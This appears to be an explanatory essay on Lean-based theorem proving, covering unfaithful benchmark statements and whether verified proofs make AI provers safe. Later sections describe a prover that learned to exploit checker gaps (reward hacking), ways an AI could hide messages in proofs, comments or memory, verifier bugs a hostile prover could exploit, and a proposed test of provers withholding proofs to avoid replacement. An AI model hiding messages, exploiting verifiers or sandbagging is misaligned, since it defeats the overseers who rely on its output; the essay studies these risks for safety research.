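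Sources can disagree about how a proved statement differed from the intended one. In 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a formulation of Erdős Problem 124. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, it succeeded because the formulation was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues instead mention an unintended extra assumption, which they say the proof never used. Both accounts could be right if the formulation had two flaws.

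### Defects in benchmark statements

Many misformalizations come from Lean's arithmetic. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns convenient values where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of −1. Subtraction in the natural numbers stops at 0, which makes 2 − 3 equal to 0.

One problem in the FormalMath benchmark defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains the same numbers and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so a subtraction that would give a negative result gives 0 instead. This makes b² − 4b equal 0 for every b up to 4, so N starts at 5 and contains neither 1 nor 2.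 N is then a proper subset of M, and the statement the prover is supposed to prove is false.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks for such hazards on about 10,000 statements from five benchmarks and produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by something that could be zero. For 398 findings, the software produced a machine-checkable certificate of a real defect. Half of these involve the unsound axioms in ProverBench, and 79 are counterexamples to the statement. The totals count several editions of the same benchmark separately, so they don't give an error rate. They also leave out mistakes that software can't detect, such as a formal statement that omits half of the question.

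These defects can lower or raise a prover's score. The same audit corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers' scores on ProofNet fell after people repaired the weakened statements.

### Lean code beside a paper

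On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. In a post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and reports that in about 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published whatever it had when some formalizations were still incomplete.

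One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive result but not the conjecture. Someone who hears that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the proof covers the conjecture.

Nobody has systematically compared the other statements with their papers, though Buzzard has no particular reason to expect failures. Some mismatches are already known. Qiu and colleagues point to a paper whose theorem requires a two-dimensional complex (a space built from triangles), a requirement missing from the Lean version, as noted in OpenAI's own documentation. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that in many of the pairs, the code differs from the paper in subtle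 or significant ways. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a similar collection of AI-made formalizations, carries a notice that Lean's kernel has checked the code but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

### Expert reading

The most direct remedy is for someone who knows both Lean and the subject to read the statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a minute, because the statement uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. It takes longer when a statement depends on concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain, because the reader has to check the new definitions too.

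A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A company called Axiom has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. Buzzard reports that the file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, but reading them at a minute per line would still take more than two working weeks. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

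Software can find the lines a person must read to check a theorem's meaning. It starts from the statement and looks up each definition used there, then the definitions those use, and so on. It skips the proofs, because how a lemma is proved doesn't affect what the theorem means. Qiu and colleagues report that in a project on Brownian motion, one such tool cut the number of items a person had to read from 227 to 14.

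Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one of the exceptional groups were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But this argument works only for mistakes that make a statement too strong. If one entry on the list were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

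Expert reviewers also miss unfaithful statements. Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but when Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed set of 100 statements after its release, they found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had small shifts in meaning that left the problem at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

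Language models can help check whether formal statements are faithful. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements from real Lean projects, together with the definitions behind them. The proportion of unfaithful statements was high (110 of the 197) because the researchers had searched the projects' histories for suspected mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 82.7 percent of its verdicts correct, but it missed about a fifth of the unfaithful statements. A prompt that asked for a more structured comparison reduced the misses to 7 percent but produced more false alarms.

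Some correct verdicts rested on bad reasoning. In one case the model rightly rejected a statement but dismissed the actual flaw with a false claim about algebra. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the statements and referred only the doubtful ones to a human.

### Test lemmas and attempts at disproof

A test lemma checks a definition in the way that a programmer tests a function, by trying it on cases where the answer is known. For example, if a file defines a sequence, its author can prove in Lean that the first terms are the expected ones. AlphaProof Nexus had to do this for the integer sequences it worked on. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements, more than a quarter of the collection.

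Tests can only catch a mistake that affects the cases somebody thought of. For example, suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line. The largest number of regions the lines can divide the circle into is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A definition of this sequence as powers of 2 would pass the first five tests and fail the sixth. Tests of a definition also cannot catch a theorem that misuses correct definitions.

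Trying to disprove a formal statement checks the whole statement for mistakes. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and Firsching and colleagues say that people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations. If a prover disproves a statement that experts are sure is true, the formal version is almost certainly wrong. A very short proof of a famous open problem is suspicious for the same reason. A prover can also try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, which would have exposed the word whose shortest period could not exist.

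Trying to disprove a statement doesn't help when the statement is true, hard and slightly different from the intended one. The real-valued version of Green's problem had a valid proof, and it took a message from Green to reveal the mismatch. A failed attempt at disproof is also weak evidence that a statement is true, since the prover may not be strong enough to find the counterexample.

### Proving that two versions agree

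If two people formalize the same theorem separately, a prover can check whether their versions are equivalent by proving that each implies the other. *ProofBridge* (2025) recommends this check because comparing two Lean theorems is tractable, whereas nobody knows how to measure directly whether a Lean theorem matches an English sentence.

Unfortunately, any two provable statements are logically equivalent, which also weakened the test of AlphaProof's translations. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the example

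1 + 1 = 2 ↔ Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean can now verify a proof that an easier, unrelated theorem is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. To show that the easier theorem implies Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof ignores the easier theorem and proves Fermat's Last Theorem on its own. The converse is simpler because it only requires proving the easier theorem. When Yu and colleagues gave an existing equivalence checker pairs of unrelated theorems, it accepted 94 to 96 percent of them as equivalent. A stronger prover makes this problem worse because it finds more of these irrelevant proofs.

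Their own checker compares the parts of the two statements separately. It matches up the variables, then tries to prove that the assumptions are equivalent to the assumptions and the conclusion to the conclusion. For example, it accepts these as the same theorem, with x matched to b and y to a:

- if x > 0, then x + y > 0
- if b > 0, then a + b > 0

The method reports an inconclusive result when it can prove neither a match nor a mismatch. It accepted none of the unrelated pairs and none of the statements with small edits that changed their meaning, whereas a scorer based on a language model accepted 42 percent of the edited statements. However, the method also rejects some harmless rewording. For example, it treats a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 as different statements, although each obviously follows from the other.

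*SemantEq* (2026) avoids the problem by accepting two statements as equivalent only if it can turn each into the other through a chain of permitted steps, such as renaming variables or rewriting with an equation from the library. The check takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop.

All these checks require a second formal statement that is already known to be correct, and a new theorem doesn't have one. The next best option is to compare two independently written statements, but both writers could make the same mistake, especially if the original wording is ambiguous. For example, if both read "density" as natural density when another kind was intended, their statements would be equivalent but wrong.

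### Practice problems and published results

An unfaithful statement usually does little harm when a prover only practices on it, as AlphaProof did, because a valid proof of an unintended theorem is still a valid proof. The risk is greater when training the translator that writes the statements. *SemantEq* warns that a translator trained against a judge that accepts unfaithful statements learns to produce them. This is also reward hacking, but Lean's kernel can't catch it because it checks only the proof, not whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

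An unfaithful statement can make a proof useless to people who want to rely on the result. Such statements are also likely to make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the full set, because weakened statements are easier to prove. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open problems have a weakened formal statement, which is about the rate in the audit of Formal Conjectures. If a prover solves half of these and 2 percent of the rest, it will report about 34 solutions, and 15 of them, or 44 percent, will be proofs of the wrong statement.

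It therefore makes sense to reread a statement especially carefully once a prover has solved it, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did for their Erdős and integer-sequence results. It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to fit. Arnal and colleagues keep their benchmark's statements in a file that the models can't change. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used a statement from Formal Conjectures, with only technical details such as imports and notation changed.

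Lean checks the proof of the formal theorem, not the written paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean and received a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). If they had checked only whether Lean accepted the result, they would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

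Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't claim the paper's lemma is false. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound has to check the written proof.

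## Does a checked proof make the prover safe?

When Lean accepts a proof, people learn much more about the theorem than about the AI that wrote the proof. The proof-emitting oracle was meant to be safe without knowledge of the AI. Even a hostile AI would be safe to run if people fixed the theorem in advance, used a sound verifier, released only its verdict, cut off every other way the AI could act on the world, and did nothing harmful with the result. Present provers meet some of these conditions, mostly by accident, but their developers have deliberately dropped others to make the provers more useful.

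### Who chooses the theorem

Provers that work on benchmarks mostly meet the first condition. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which several agents develop a Lean proof together. One file holds the target theorem, which the agents cannot change, and a second holds the benchmark's definitions. The agents write everything else. One target theorem concerns a family of subsets of an n-element set. If the size of every subset leaves remainder a when divided by k, and the size of the overlap between any two leaves a different remainder, b, then the family has at most n members. Maestro's proof of this theorem is 344 lines long.

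Another of Maestro's tasks is to write a program and prove that it meets a specification. People set the specification, but the agents choose the program that the theorem is about.

AlphaProof Nexus lets its agents edit marked parts of the statement, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses this setup to test a newer system, h1, on six of the same Erdős problems. Choosing the truth value gives an agent hardly any influence, because at most one of the two values has a proof. Like the oracle, the agent can only find that proof or fail to. The optimization problem, in which Nexus chose a schedule of parameters, gives the agent more influence, because many schedules might satisfy the theorem and the agent decides which one people get.

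Lemmas invented by an agent are a milder case because they don't change the final theorem. The choice of lemma wouldn't matter if people saw only whether the proof passed, but it does matter when they add the lemma to a library and build on it. Definitions written by an agent are riskier, since they can change what the final theorem means.

### What leaves the box

The oracle releases one bit. Provers release whole proofs, which people publish and read and which other networks train on.

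In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano warned that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. A commenter on the post added that the checker already excludes false information, so the danger is a correct answer that the AI has turned against the reader in every respect except its correctness.

A long proof has a lot of room for hidden messages. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. If one line in a thousand offers a free choice between two valid forms, the file can carry 13,000 hidden bits, or about 1,600 characters, which is most of a page of English. Such a message is poorly suited to a human reader, who would need to know how to decode it.

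Lean ignores comments, so an agent can write anything in them in plain language. Agents wrote all the comments in Maestro's files, whereas humans wrote the ones in AlphaProof's published Olympiad proofs. Exporting the proof term removes the comments but preserves the agent's lemma names and its choice among valid proofs. Christiano's remedy was to extract the shortest proof, breaking ties by dictionary order. None of the provers described so far does anything comparable, although AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic narrows the choice by favoring short proofs.

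Other networks also read the proofs. Pythagoras-Prover learned from proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, and each new Nexus session reads the comments that earlier sessions left in the file. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, Max von Hippel, co-founder of the startup Benchify, suggests that an agent's memory could be a "steganographic scratchpad", a place to hide messages inside something that looks innocent. An AI could use this memory to prepare an attack over many sessions that each look harmless.

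No public report describes a prover hiding a message in a proof. But the oracle's designers wanted safety that did not depend on the AI's good behavior, and the safety of publishing a proof does depend on it.

### Opening the proof

Compiling a Lean file can run programs, whereas a proof in set theory is only text. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean, he compiled them in a sandbox because, as he explains on Xena, AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

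Buzzard's machine then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and it compiled there. That is no reason to doubt the result, but the company that generated the proof also provided the computer for compiling it, whereas Alice's verifier belonged to the people who distrusted the AI.

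The documentation for SafeVerify, the program that checks Nexus's finished proofs, says that SafeVerify does not guard against code that alters files during compilation, and advises users to compile in a sandbox first. Lean's own command for re-checking a project, `lake check`, now uses a sandbox unless the user passes `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

Lean's manual classifies submissions as honest or malicious according to their purpose. A submission full of mistakes is still honest if it was meant to be a valid proof, but unreviewed AI output counts as malicious by default. The oracle rests on the same assumption, which Lean's developers now apply to ordinary software that mathematicians use every day.

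### How sound the verifier is

Because of the kernel bugs of summer 2026, the third condition failed for the versions of Lean in use at the time. A hostile prover could have exploited the Collatz bug to make the official kernel accept any statement.

Since then, de Moura (2026) has presented con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that some collection of sets satisfies the accepted statements. No collection of sets can satisfy a contradiction, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of `False`. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that caused the Collatz bug.

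The guarantee still holds only if the set theory is consistent and the official kernel made no mistake when it checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To guard against that, Lean's developers had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would probably not affect both versions in the same way.

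An AI, Anthropic's Claude, also did most of the work on con-leche, writing the kernel and its consistency proof under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, people presumably built the verifier. Claude's authorship matters less than it may seem, because people can read the consistency theorem and have an older program check its proof. Trust in the newest kernel then still depends on the oldest one.

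The remaining weakness is that the largest proofs, which people are least able to read, are also the hardest to check independently. De Moura writes that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to projects like Anthropic's, and one repository already has more than 50 million lines.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. This is consistent with the DeepSeek case, because that model wrote whole proofs rather than working as an agent, and the fault it learned to use was outside the kernel. Breitner's observation is reassuring about current agents, but it can't show that the third condition is unnecessary, because the oracle's designers had in mind an AI that would hide its attempts. When an AI-written Lean proof of the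 Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the community turned to con-leche to check it.

### How isolated the prover is

AlphaProof comes closest to Alice's sealed chamber, although nobody built it for that purpose. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a search in which every action is a tactic, so the network can't open a web page or write to a person. Between attempts, it keeps only what training has stored in its parameters. But Lean's `run_tac` tactic executes code, so the environment has to block or confine it.

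General agents are at the other extreme. AxProverBase can search the web, and Numina-Lean-Agent is an ordinary programming agent connected to Lean. Their developers gave them these tools because the tools help. Von Hippel warns that harmless-looking tools can together give an agent abilities nobody meant to grant, and mentions the standard commands `curl` (transfers data over a network), `man` (displays manuals) and `cat` (prints files). No general procedure can determine, for every set of tools, whether it lets an agent communicate secretly with other agents. He thinks people should still try to prove that particular sets of tools don't allow this, now that AI is making proofs easier to produce.

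AlphaProof is the prover with the best isolation, but it has been surpassed. Nexus's basic agent did far better on the Erdős problems than AlphaProof's tree search, and it runs on a general model trained on a large part of the internet.

### Filtering an AI and training one

The oracle's builders start with a capable AI whose aims they don't know and use the verifier to filter its output. AlphaProof and the open provers became capable largely because their developers used the checker during training. The difference matters for safety because a test that works well as a filter can fail as a training target.

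*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose one training method in ten produces an aligned AI, meaning one whose aims match its developers' intentions. A test passes 90 percent of aligned AIs and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If developers train 100 AIs and only then apply the test, 9 of the 10 aligned AIs pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the AIs that pass are therefore aligned.

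Now suppose the developers train each AI to pass the test, and a slight change is enough to get a misaligned AI through. Nearly all of the 100 will pass, but only about 10 will be aligned. The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If Alice asks strangers on the street to translate "I want a million pounds", the first to succeed probably speaks French. If Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the test, the first person to walk past can look up the translation without speaking French.

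How much filtering helps depends on how many AIs are aligned and how much more likely those are to pass. If 1 percent of AIs are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, an AI that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. A commenter also pointed out that alignment methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them won't help much. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the sharp division between tests for training and tests for filtering. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of alignment. The reply argues that some of these are worth training on and others are better kept for filtering.

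Lean reliably checks whether a proof is valid, but a valid proof is almost no evidence of the prover's aims, because a hostile prover can write one as well as a friendly prover can. If 10 of 100 provers are friendly, the rest are hostile, and both kinds pass 95 percent of the time, then on average 9.5 friendly and 85.5 hostile provers pass, and the friendly share is still 10 percent.

Training on proofs may well change what an AI is disposed to do, but the reward is the same whether the change is good or bad for people. This is fine for the oracle, whose design works without any knowledge of the AI's aims, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that training on proofs will make an AI trustworthy in general.

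Training against a checker also makes it less useful for screening finished proofs, because the prover can learn to exploit a flaw that the same checker won't catch later. Developers could train against Lean's official kernel and use the verified kernels only for the final check. If they discarded every prover that failed and trained another, they would still be selecting for provers that pass, but much more weakly than by rewarding each accepted attempt.

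### Aims beyond the proof

On ordinary attempts, rewarding accepted proofs is the same as rewarding valid ones, so training can't distinguish a network that has learned to write valid proofs from one that has learned to write whatever the checker accepts. The two differ only when the checker makes an error. DeepSeek's small prover encountered such an error and learned to write proofs with gaps that the checker missed.

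A strange combination of tactics happened to earn a reward, and training made it more common. This kind of reward hacking could happen even in a prover that has no concept of a checker. It doesn't require the prover to choose its outputs for their effects on the world, as the oracle's designers worried an AI might.

There is a good argument that AlphaProof has no aims beyond its proofs. Its reward depends only on the current proof and stops when the proof is finished, which is roughly the episodic condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke set for their oracles. In the main phase of training, the network was given goals and assumptions in Lean, and no plan involving people could have increased its reward. Much of the looking ahead happens in the tree search, which is human-written code that compares proof states and doesn't consider escape plans.

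However, training rewards behavior regardless of what produces it. A network with some further aim that good proofs happened to serve would earn the same rewards as one without that aim. An episodic reward doesn't encourage aims that outlast the episode, but it doesn't remove them either if they don't lower the reward. AlphaProof also had some exposure to the human world, because its first stage of training used public code and mathematics. Yudkowsky's worry about powerful optimizers whose only goal is to answer questions concerns systems much stronger than a network that suggests six tactics at a time.

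The first argument is more convincing for AlphaProof. Nothing in AlphaProof's training required it to model the outside world, and it has few ways to affect it. The argument weakens as provers get longer tasks and more tools, and it hardly applies to Gemini or Claude, which learned from human writing and human ratings as well as from automatically checked tasks. They may have acquired any aims they have long before anyone connected them to Lean.

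No published experiment appears to have tested these arguments on provers, although some tests would be fairly easy. Researchers could train one prover with a deliberately flawed checker and another with a sound one, then repair the flaw and give both provers programming tasks with different loopholes. If the first prover cheated more often, its training would have taught it more than how to exploit the original flaw. Researchers could also give a general agent theorems of equal difficulty and tell it that proving some of them would lead to its replacement. A lower success rate on those theorems would suggest that it was withholding proofs. It is also unknown whether a network trained on another prover's valid proofs can pick up unwanted tendencies from them.

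### Proofs about programs

The last condition, that people do nothing harmful with the result, is easy to meet when the theorem is about prime numbers but harder when it is about a program that somebody will run. Modern versions of the oracle idea are mostly about such programs.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can require safety proofs even from an AI nobody understands, and trust those proofs whatever the AI's aims. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. The verifier for Metamath, the proof system that GPT-f used, is about 300 lines of Python.

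In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers a useful algorithm, and people write a specification with AI's help. AI then produces a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. They call this proof-carrying code, an idea they trace to George Necula's 1998 thesis. Finally, the hardware runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate until it had checked a proof that the job was safe.

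Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs in such a world will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Networks would instead write what they discover as ordinary code. In a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that a network can export more of its knowledge this way as it becomes more intelligent.

The claim about proofs is correct if the checker is sound, but it covers less than the oracle's safety argument did. The oracle released one bit, whereas here the AI releases a program and can choose anything the specification leaves open. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to contain the same records as the input, in order of date. If exactly ten dates are shared, each by two records, then each pair can come out in either order, so there are 1,024 correct outputs. The program could use the order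 to pass on ten bits, and the proof would still be valid. Christiano's 2010 post gives a more drastic example, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI.

Von Hippel acknowledges this problem. He promotes scalable formal oversight, a term Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined for using formal methods to contain AI. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the model itself. In his letter *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he gives the example of asking an AI for a calculator app along with a proof that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behavior. He also argues there that changing a model's parameters can't make it refuse every bad request, because the same skill is good in one setting and bad in another. An engineer and a thief may both ask how to break into a bank's computers, and the thief can claim to be the engineer.

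Von Hippel lists several flaws in his own proposal. The AI might hack the verifier, or its code might be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to rule out. A proof requirement also can't stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon, since an explanation in English can't be proved or disproved. He also writes that if people don't know how a boxed superintelligence could get out, they are probably its means of escape. He recommends the approach because it solves some problems for which he knows no better solution.

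A reader of von Hippel's post worried that the research could backfire by making possibly misaligned agents better at programming. Von Hippel shares the concern, but he loosely guesses that AI will become superhuman at software engineering within two years anyway, so he would rather have some means of formal control ready.

### Proof-carrying output

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to single decisions. In their proof-carrying output, an AI returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer follows published rules. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. Given signed inputs x and an answer y, the pair complies if and only if

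φ(x, y) = 1.

For example, suppose the rule sets a tax of 20 percent on income above 10,000. If x is a signed statement of an income of 50,000, only y = 8,000 complies, so the AI has no freedom in choosing its answer. If the rule instead required a recommended product to cost less than 100, thousands of answers might comply, and the AI could pick any of them for reasons of its own.

Before anyone acts on the answer, the user has an independent program check the proof, then records a cryptographic commitment in an append-only ledger. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checking program, but keeps them hidden until an audit. Nobody can later deny the decision or replace the proof with a better one. If someone finds a bug in the checking program, auditors can use the recorded versions to tell which decisions relied on the faulty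 version.

Avni and colleagues built working examples for taxes, self-driving cars and recommendations. They limit the method to rules that a computer can decide and exclude free-form prose. They treat whether the inputs are genuine and whether the rule is the right one as separate problems. A tax calculation based on a false income statement complies with the rule but gives the wrong amount.

### Specifying safety in the physical world

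A proof about the physical world always has the form "if the world behaves like this model, then this plan is safe". The checker can confirm that the plan is safe in the model, but not that the world behaves like the model. A reader of von Hippel's post thinks that better tools for writing specifications won't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes the world. In *Asking the Right Question*, the researcher Brando Miranda similarly has the verifier check the answer and a human check the question.

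The most detailed argument about this took place in the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), which lists projects including verified engineering models and a provably unpickable mechanical lock. The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports research on verification but doubts that any of the proposals guarantee safety. He asks what formal specification for a biology laboratory would block dangerous outcomes without also blocking valuable research on preventing them.

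Omohundro replied that a security claim always refers to a stated class of attackers, and that engineers can choose a wider class where more is at stake. He also accepted that an attacker may exploit weaknesses below the level that the model describes. A proof that a building will stand relies on the strength of its steel beams, which somebody could have weakened at the factory. Software proofs rely on memory chips keeping their contents, but in an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some parts of a chip so often that bits flip in neighboring parts. He proposes including such weaknesses in the model. That works for known weaknesses, but there is no proof that the list is complete.

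Another dispute was whether anyone can prove useful bounds on the behavior of a large neural network. The simplest method follows ranges of values through a calculation. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Over the billions of operations in a language model, the ranges become too wide to be useful. Omohundro said that better methods keep track of such connections, and that nobody has to verify the network, because people can require it to produce a simpler program with a proof and refuse to let it act in dangerous settings if it can't. A commenter answered that systems under this restriction would almost certainly be too weak to compete with unrestricted ones, at least if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

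Others doubted that people understand human values well enough to formalize them. Omohundro suggested starting with smaller things, such as proving that a voting system follows its own rules. The critic found this more feasible but pointed out that it wouldn't prevent an AI from designing a biological weapon.

The lock is a good test because it is much simpler than a laboratory or a society, but the commenters still couldn't easily say what counts as picking it. One asked about a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth. Omohundro proposed separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that attackers can't learn about the correct key from the part they can reach.

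Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that the project would fail. He wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design for an unpickable lock or nobody has made three copies of it. The supporter wins if experts have seriously tried and failed to pick such a lock by the end of 2027. The supporter later put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started after six months.

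## Is an AI that proves theorems useful?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob calls the oracle that outputs proofs useless because people rarely know which theorem they need, and because progress in mathematics won't determine whether the world survives advanced AI. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a good use. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, so people can now judge how useful that answer is.

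### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. If so, a standard formula, li(x), gives a very good estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis implies

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

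for every x from 2,657 upward. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the bound guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million. (Direct counting had already shown that the real error there is about 38,000.)

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released it only as Lean code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). There is no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Lean's official kernel, the verified kernel con-leche and several independent checkers then accepted the export.

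Another attempt from the same day shows how much the checker contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

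Alice's machine could have handled this question. People had fixed the theorem long before anyone had a proof, and a checker could verify the answer. (Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger than ZF, so the proof doesn't literally show that ZF proves the hypothesis.)

Bob asked what anyone would do with the answer. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these can now drop the condition. One of the more practical is about a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. The test always gives the right answer if the hypothesis also holds for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Four of the five main theorems in Alpöge's library concern these functions, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. But programmers have long used a randomized version of Miller's test,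 which after 20 rounds wrongly passes a composite number less than once in a trillion times. Since 2002 they have also had a fast test that doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

Mathematicians expect to gain more from the ideas in the proof, which an oracle's true-or-false answer would not have contained. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that the proof appears to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to other fields. He expects people to need some time to digest it.

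### A problem whose answer matters less than its solution

A famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses the solution as a turning point for the profession.

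In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Their proof numerically constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They used AI heavily for both results and supplied Lean proofs. Tao considers the Euler paper readable, while the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work. Unlike the Riemann proof, both results also have written arguments that people can read, so Lean provides a second check.

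Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem was not important for its direct physical application. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can do, and a proof either way would not radically change those simulations. He also worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

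Tao's concern is a stronger objection to the oracle than Bob's. Hard problems are valuable partly because people invent new methods while trying to solve them. A one-bit answer from the oracle would remove much of the reason to keep trying without providing a method, so for some problems it could be worse for mathematics than no answer.

### Formalizing what people had already proved

Two other large results of 2026 came from formalization, which means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check it. The proofs were of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians proved over several decades.

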